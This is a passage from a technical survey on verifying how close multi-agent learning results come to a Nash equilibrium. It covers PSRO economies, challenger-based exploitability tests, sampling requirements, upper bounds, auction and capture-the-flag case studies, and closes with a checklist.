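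The two households worked similar hours under independent learning, but under PSRO the less productive household worked and consumed more than the other, and the more productive one worked mainly at the firm where its skills counted most. PSRO also led to lower tax rates, but the government collected about as much revenue because people worked more. Inflation was on target on average under both methods, but it was very high in some quarters under independent learning.

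Dwarakanath and colleagues tested which solution was closer to an equilibrium by letting one type at a time switch to the policy it had learned under the other method. Households could not gain by switching in either economy. The government could gain 0.06% under independent learning and nothing under PSRO, and the total gain was also lower under PSRO.

This test is much easier than the one Curry and colleagues used, since each type had only one alternative policy, and some third policy might have done much better. Dwarakanath and colleagues also report only one solution per method, so we do not know whether PSRO would reach the same economy from a different start.

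### More recent economic models

Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, put the government in a separate layer. The government sets tax rates first, and households then respond. The algorithm improves one policy at a time in small steps while holding the others at their latest versions, so it is a damped form of iterated best response. Because households observe the tax rates, their behaviour can change with a new rate even while their policies are fixed. The government can therefore account for their reactions when it learns.

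In a simulation with many households, firms and banks, this raised social welfare well above its level in a free market. The method can also fit a model to data, by using the outer layer to set how rational the agents are. In a market game, Evans and colleagues reproduced the large price swings that occur with human players, which perfectly rational players would not produce. They report no deviation gains for any of these experiments.

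Another approach is to remove most of the strategic interaction. In *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025), households decide how much to save at each possible interest rate, and the simulation then finds the rate at which borrowing equals lending. Households respond only to the rate, not to each other's policies. This avoids the collapse that Curry and colleagues had to prevent, but it cannot represent a firm large enough to set its own prices.

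*Economic World Model* (2026) trains a network on survey data to predict how households change their behaviour when their circumstances change, instead of computing best responses. It takes the government's actions from historical records. Such a model may describe people better than one that assumes they optimise. But its predictions may fail under a new policy if people adapt in ways that the data do not contain, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Models in which agents learn to respond to each policy are meant to avoid this problem.

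### Comparing the experiments

| | Diplomacy, plain loop | Economy with 100 consumers | Economy with two households, PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 7 | 111 | 6 |
| Policies in training | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Starting point | imitation of people | untrained, in stages | untrained |
| Opponents in training | latest network | latest policies, still changing | mix of past policies |
| Test for remaining gains | search with more candidates than in training | further training of one type | switch to one other policy |
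| Gain found | 34 points, from 14% to 48% | at most 10% of the improvement in training | close to zero |

In all three cases, agents shared networks, which kept the number of policies small. None of the experiments used the loop in its simplest form, with exact best responses from an arbitrary start. They made the updates less abrupt by sampling, taking small steps or using a mix of past policies, and human games or staged training helped the larger systems avoid a bad start.

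The differences between the measured gains in the last row may reflect the tests as much as the policies, so they don't establish that the economies came much closer to equilibrium than Diplomacy did. The tests became weaker from left to right. The Diplomacy exploiter searched more widely than the agents had in training. The test in the larger economy used the same learning algorithm that had just stopped making progress, and the test in the smaller one tried a single alternative.

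Which equilibrium the agents reach also matters more in an economy than in Diplomacy. Diplomacy scores always add up to 1, so a different equilibrium can only redistribute them. Different runs seemed to develop slightly different habits, since a plain-loop agent scored 12.9% against six agents from other runs, a little below an even share of 14.3%. In the economy without exports, by contrast, nearly everyone was worse off in most runs than in the best one.

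## How can one tell that a settled result is close to an equilibrium?

In a large game, nobody can check exactly whether an agent could still gain by changing its policy, so iterated best response often stops when the policies or payoffs stop changing. This is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because they can also stop changing far from one. Heavy damping can make policies look settled, as it did for the four Cournot firms, and there are other causes too.

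### Why a loop may stop too early

The loop may search too narrow a set of policies, in which case the reported ε covers only deviations within that set. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) call this the *false precision problem* in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, which uses iterated best response to study auctions where people can bid on packages of goods. In their extreme example, the program allows only bids of zero, so it reports an equilibrium with an ε of 0 because no bidder has anything else to switch to. In the real auction, a bidder could win everything for a penny if the others bid zero. Limiting bids to a few levels or to a fixed fraction of the bidder's value can cause a milder version of the problem.

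The oracle may also be too weak to find an improvement. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained challengers to beat fixed versions of a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The challengers beat an early version, saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions with 100,000 steps or more. The program was still far from perfect, since it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels. The researchers think the challenger, which started from a random network, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

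If payoffs come from simulations, noise can hide a real gain. With 100 simulated games whose results typically vary by 1, the estimated gain has a typical error of 0.1, so a gain of 0.05 can't be told apart from noise. Bosshard and colleagues found that noise can also prevent the loop from settling. Their program computed bids for 160 possible values of the goods, and ε depends on the largest error among them. Adding more values could make the result less accurate, because each one added another chance of a large error.

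A long cycle can look like convergence too. In Shapley's game, under fictitious play, one player shows paper and the other scissors for 140 rounds in a row. A program that stops after 100 rounds without a change would stop during this run, although the first player could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by showing rock. Later runs are even longer, so no fixed waiting time is safe.

Finally, the policies may be bad in situations that rarely come up when everyone follows them. Timbers and colleagues' challenger learned to beat a strong Go program by steering the game into positions that the program had probably seen only very early in its training. The program passed at the end, when it estimated a high probability that it had won. It lost because the computer rules left the challenger's dead stones, which had no way to avoid capture, on the board. Human players would have removed them, and the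 program would have won. Giving the program more time to search made this weakness harder to find but did not remove it. Games between copies of the program would not have revealed it.

In other cases, the deviation gain really is zero but the policies are still unconvincing. Suppose a firm threatens a price war if a competitor enters its market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the firm gets 2. If it enters, each of them would lose 1 in a price war or earn 1 by sharing the market. Staying out is the competitor's best response to the threat, and the firm never has to carry out the threat if the competitor stays out, so neither can gain by deviating and NashConv is zero. But if the competitor did enter, the firm would be better off sharing the market than starting a price war.

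A Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it depends only on the payoffs that agents expect at the start. The stricter *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires agents to best respond, given their beliefs, in every situation, including those that should never arise. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) applies this standard to auctions with several rounds, where a bidder may have to respond to a bid that nobody expected.

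### Exact best responses

The most reliable test is to compute an exact best response for each agent and see how much the agent gains by switching to it. With the other agents' policies fixed, this response can be computed by working backwards from the end of the game. That takes 30 microseconds in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, whereas Timbers and colleagues' challenger needed 150 seconds of training.

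The test should use the real game, even if the agents learned in a simplified one. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents with a learned model of the game but computes NashConv without it, querying the trained network in every situation of the real game and computing best responses with the true probabilities of chance events. Each agent's best response must also use only what that agent knows. A game tree lists simultaneous moves one after the other, and a best response that could see the first move would overstate the gain.

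Exact computation becomes impractical as games grow. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about $10^{160}$.

### What a challenger can show

In larger games, one can train a new agent, the challenger, against the fixed policies. Apart from sampling error, the challenger's gain is a lower bound on the most an agent could gain by deviating, which may be large even if the challenger gains nothing. *NashPG* (2025) computes exploitability exactly in four games. For three larger ones, it trains a challenger for 10,000 updates and describes the result as a lower bound.

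To measure how much a challenger can miss, Timbers and colleagues tested simple policies in two-player Texas hold'em, where they could calculate the true NashConv. They compared their trained challenger with *local best response*, a shallow search that uses poker-specific rules of thumb.

| Policy being tested | True NashConv | Found by trained challenger | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
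| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random actions | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the gain in one case, and that case differed between methods. Since every result is a lower bound, it makes sense to run several challengers and keep the highest gain for each agent. Here, that would have found about 99% or more of NashConv for all three policies.

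Matches against strong opponents are less informative. In Leduc hold'em, a policy very close to equilibrium won an average of 0.72 per game against a poorly trained agent, while the trained challenger won about 2.2 and a best responder would have won about 2.4. An equilibrium policy protects its user against losses but is not tailored to an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move equally often only breaks even on average against a player who always shows rock.

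A challenger needs a fair chance of success. It should have more resources than the agents had in training, as the Diplomacy exploiters did. Starting from a copy of the policy it is trying to beat may avoid the problem in chess, since a copy wins some of its games. One should also test the challenger on policies with known weaknesses, because if it misses those, its failure to find weaknesses in other policies is little evidence that they have none. All this can take a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day in their experiments on large games.

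### Adding up the errors

Let $b_i$ be the payoff of agent $i$'s true best response, and $\hat b_i$ the payoff of the best policy that the oracle has found. If agent $i$'s current policy is within ε of the best one found, and the oracle misses the true best by at most δ, the deviation gain is

$$b_i - U_i(\pi) = \big(\hat b_i - U_i(\pi)\big) + \big(b_i - \hat b_i\big) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If this holds for every agent, the policies form an $(\varepsilon + \delta)$-equilibrium.

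A stopping rule normally checks only ε. Farias and colleagues' rule, for example, doesn't check δ. Training for longer may reduce δ but doesn't measure it.

In some models, δ has a theoretical bound, such as the one for influence-based abstraction. But Congeduti and colleagues note that their bound is intractable to compute for large problems, because that would mean knowing exactly how well the neural network predicts cases it has never seen.

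### How many episodes does the test need?

Sampling adds another error. Suppose we play each episode once with an agent's old policy and once with a new one, and the difference in payoff has a standard deviation of σ. The average difference over $N$ episodes then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. For a gain of $g$ to equal two standard errors, we need

$$N = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

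If σ is 1, detecting a gain $g$ of 0.01 takes 40,000 episodes, and detecting a gain of 0.001 takes four million. If 20 agents have different roles, testing one new policy per agent for a gain of 0.01 takes 800,000 episodes.

Even then, a test that requires two standard errors detects a true gain of exactly 0.01 only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be below 0.01 as above it. With 160,000 episodes, the test detects the gain about 98% of the time.

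Trying many policies creates the opposite problem. If we independently test 20 new policies that are no better than the old one, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear better by at least two standard errors. Choosing the best candidate on one set of episodes and measuring its gain on another corrects for this.

*Common random numbers*, which means testing both policies on the same random events, such as the same cards or competing bids, can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose each policy's payoff has a variance of 1. If the two policies face independent random events, the difference in payoffs has a variance of 2, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 80,000 pairs of episodes. If they face the same events, their payoffs tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the difference is 0.1, and 4,000 pairs are enough. In Bosshard and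 colleagues' auctions, this technique reduced the number of samples per payoff estimate from 200,000 to 10,000 and made the search about 36 times as fast.

### Upper bounds

Testing alternative policies can't prove that an agent has little to gain by switching, no matter how many fail to do better. An upper bound on the gain has to come from the structure of the game, as Weintraub and colleagues' bound for oblivious equilibrium does. The simplest bound comes from a limit on payoffs. If an agent can never earn more than 10 and its policy already earns 9.8, it can gain at most 0.2 by switching.

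Bosshard and colleagues derive a bound that covers infinitely many possible values and bids. To see how it works, suppose you and an opponent bid for one item, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. Your opponent's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and they bid half of it. If the item is worth $v$ to you and you bid $b$, up to 0.5, you win with probability $2b$ and expect to earn $2b(v - b)$. Your best bid is $v/2$, which earns $v^2/2$ on average.

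Now suppose that your policy is to bid 0.25 whenever your value is between 0.5 and 0.6:

| Your value | Earned by bidding 0.25 | Earned by best bid | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The gains at the two ends of an interval also bound the gain at every value in between. The payoff from any fixed bid is a straight line in $v$, equal to the chance of winning times $v$, minus the expected payment. The best-response payoff is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is convex and cannot rise above the straight line between its two endpoints. The gain is therefore at most the gap between two straight lines, which is largest at one end. This limits the gain to 0.005 at any value from 0.5 to 0.6. Repeating this for every interval and every bidder gives an ε for the whole auction.

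Without convexity, checking more values would never be enough to bound the gain, because it could have a narrow peak between any two of them. The proof requires a bidder's payoff to be linear in their value, values to have upper and lower limits, and bidders' values to be independent of each other. If these conditions fail, Bosshard and colleagues can only estimate ε. The bound also relies on accurate best responses at the ends of each interval, and they find these responses by numerical search and simulation.

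To save time, their program searches with a limited set of policies and rough payoff estimates, then checks the result against all possible bids. Thoma and colleagues extend the check to auctions with several rounds by showing how to combine the possible losses from each round.

For other games, *certificates* may help. A certificate is a part of the game tree that is enough to prove how close the policies are to an equilibrium, whatever happens in the rest of the tree. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) shows that checking a certificate takes time proportional to its size, and the certificate may be far smaller than the game. However, some games with hidden information have no small certificate. The method in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) needs only a simulator that plays the game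 from start to finish, and its certificates hold with high probability.

### Stopping when progress stops

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) had to decide when to stop without knowing how good their oracle was. In their game, attackers move through a network of locations towards flags, and defenders try to intercept them. The attackers choose one of three fixed rules, such as taking the shortest path to the nearest flag. All defenders follow the same fixed rule, but a coordinator can hide parts of the map from each defender, which changes where that defender goes.

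With two defenders and 200 locations, there are up to $2^{400}$ ways to hide parts of the map. Frost and colleagues used double oracle to avoid listing them all. The attackers' oracle compares the three rules. The coordinator's oracle is a neural network that learns to hide one location at a time, with no bound on how far it may fall short of a best response.

The algorithm stops when the expected number of captures changes by less than a set amount and the attackers have added no new rule. The second condition keeps it from stopping too early. On a small map with 12 locations, the attackers at first captured one flag per game. The coordinator found a way to stop their current rule, but they switched to another, so the expected number of captures stayed at one. A program that checked only this number would have stopped there, but after further rounds the number fell to 0.5 and then to 0.

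On one map with 200 locations, the value twice reached zero and then rose again when the attackers added a new rule. The coordinator eventually kept captures at zero against all three rules, compared with two captures when defenders could see the whole map.

Frost and colleagues could certify an equilibrium only when the final result was zero captures. The comparison of the three rules shows that the attackers cannot gain, and the coordinator cannot gain because captures cannot fall below zero. If the loop stops at 0.5 captures, the coordinator could gain at most 0.5, but we do not know whether it could gain anything.

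This uncertainty affected some of Frost and colleagues' other results. They tried ten random starting positions for each of three combinations of map and defence rule. Hiding parts of the map reduced average captures in all three, from 0.80 to 0.50, 1.30 to 0.60 and 1.40 to 0.65. Some starting positions made further improvement impossible. For others, they could not tell whether no better choice existed or the network had failed to find one.

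Even a zero-capture result depends on accurate payoffs. During the search, each entry in the payoff table was an estimate from 20 games. If the attackers had a 14% chance of a capture in each game, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no captures in all 20. The rules involve little randomness, so this was probably a minor problem here, but it would matter in a noisier game. The certificate also covers only the three attack rules. The coordinator's choices tended to work badly against rules they were not designed for, so a fourth rule might well succeed.

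### An exact comparison in large games

Until recently, researchers mostly compared learning methods by exact exploitability in very small games or by matches between agents in large ones. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote fast programs that compute exact exploitability in five larger games. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on nine-cell boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, and each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

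They used these programs to test a hypothesis about *policy gradient* methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in small steps towards actions that earn more. Many researchers believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information because they cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the methods would do well with the right settings. One of them, *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), chooses the next policy by maximising

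$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(a)] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

where KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term alone would give a best response. The second keeps the policy close to a default policy ρ, which works like entropy regularisation if ρ is uniform. The third keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$, which is a form of damping. Two widely used methods, PPO and PPG, also reward randomness and limit the size of each step, though in different ways.

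Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each method in each game. They then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, so that a lucky first run would not count in a method's favour. This took 7,000 training runs of ten million steps each.

| Method | Approach | Exploitability compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, PPO, PPG | policy gradients | lowest overall, and about the same for all three |
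| R-NaD | policy gradients with a different kind of regularisation | sometimes close to the best, usually higher |
| NFSP | fictitious play with neural networks | sometimes close to the best, usually higher |
| PSRO | double oracle with learned best responses | mostly much higher, although some runs found an equilibrium in one game |
| ESCHER | regret minimisation in each situation | much higher in all five games |

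The matches between agents gave a similar ranking. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, MMD averaged 0.28 to 0.49 per match against PSRO, depending on the game, and 0.09 to 0.30 against NFSP. Matches among the three leading methods were nearly even.

The results are evidence against using methods that learn a best response in every round, at least in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and a limited training budget. Each round of PSRO is a full learning problem, so ten million steps may cover only a few rounds. Anyone considering PSRO or neural fictitious play for such a game should first compare it with a well-tuned policy gradient method.

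The study included no games with many players or partly shared interests, so we can't conclude from it which method is best for them. It also did not test exact best responses or the plain loop. Rudolph and colleagues note that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and that other settings or longer training could change the ranking. In preliminary experiments, all methods were still improving after ten million steps.

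### Minimising the deviation gains directly

Since NashConv is zero only at an equilibrium, one could also treat it as a quantity to minimise. In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of showing heads. The first player expects $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ and could get $|2q-1|$ by best responding. The second expects the negative of the first player's payoff and could get $|2p-1|$. The current payoffs cancel out when we add the two gains, so

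$$\text{NashConv} = |2p - 1| + |2q - 1|$$

Reducing this sum moves both probabilities directly to one half, without cycling, but each player no longer pursues their own payoff. If both show heads 90% of the time, the first player earns 0.64 and would earn more by showing heads even more often. Minimising NashConv instead makes the first player show heads less often, because this reduces what the second could gain. The method therefore requires a central program that knows everyone's payoffs.

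In larger games, NashConv is hard to compute because it depends on best responses. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, train approximate best responses alongside the policies. The responses are trained to increase the estimated gains, and the policies to reduce them. With only one response per agent, training can cycle too, because the response has to be relearned from scratch whenever the policies change a lot. Martin and Sandholm therefore use either a neural network that takes the current policies as input and returns a response to them, or a set of ten candidate responses per agent that can specialise in different situations.

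Both versions converged in Shapley's game and in a three-player version of matching pennies, where all the other gradient-based methods tested diverged. They also converged fastest in two- and three-player Kuhn poker. However, if the learned responses are weak, the estimated gains may fall while the true gains remain large. A low training score is therefore not enough to show that the result is close to an equilibrium, and one still needs to check it with an exact best response or a new challenger.

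In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) avoids this problem by computing exact best responses with linear programming. In a three-player Kuhn poker game with five cards, minimising the sum of the players' gains reduced the largest gain to 0.0016. Minimising the largest gain directly reduced it only to 0.0236, because the maximum changes more abruptly when a different player comes to have the most to gain.

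With six cards, fictitious play did better than this method throughout the run, although its results fluctuated more. The best approach in the five-card game was to run fictitious play for 1,000 rounds, take the policies with the smallest gain so far, and improve them by minimising the sum. This brought the largest gain below 0.0001. Taking the best policies instead of the latest ones also makes sense for other methods whose gains fluctuate, as long as one measures the gains accurately.

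### A checklist

1. Fix the policies that you intend to use, including any averaging, and test them in the original game with all available actions.
2. Compute every agent's exact best response if the game is small enough.
3. Otherwise, train several kinds of challenger for each agent, with more resources than the loop had. First check that they can exploit policies with known weaknesses.
4. Measure each gain on new episodes, and use enough of them to detect the smallest gain that matters.
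5. Look for an upper bound based on payoff limits, convexity or a certificate. If there is none, report the measured gains as lower bounds.
6. Report the largest gain and the sum, and compare them with the range of payoffs.
7. If the policies must also work after mistakes or surprises, repeat the test from those situations.
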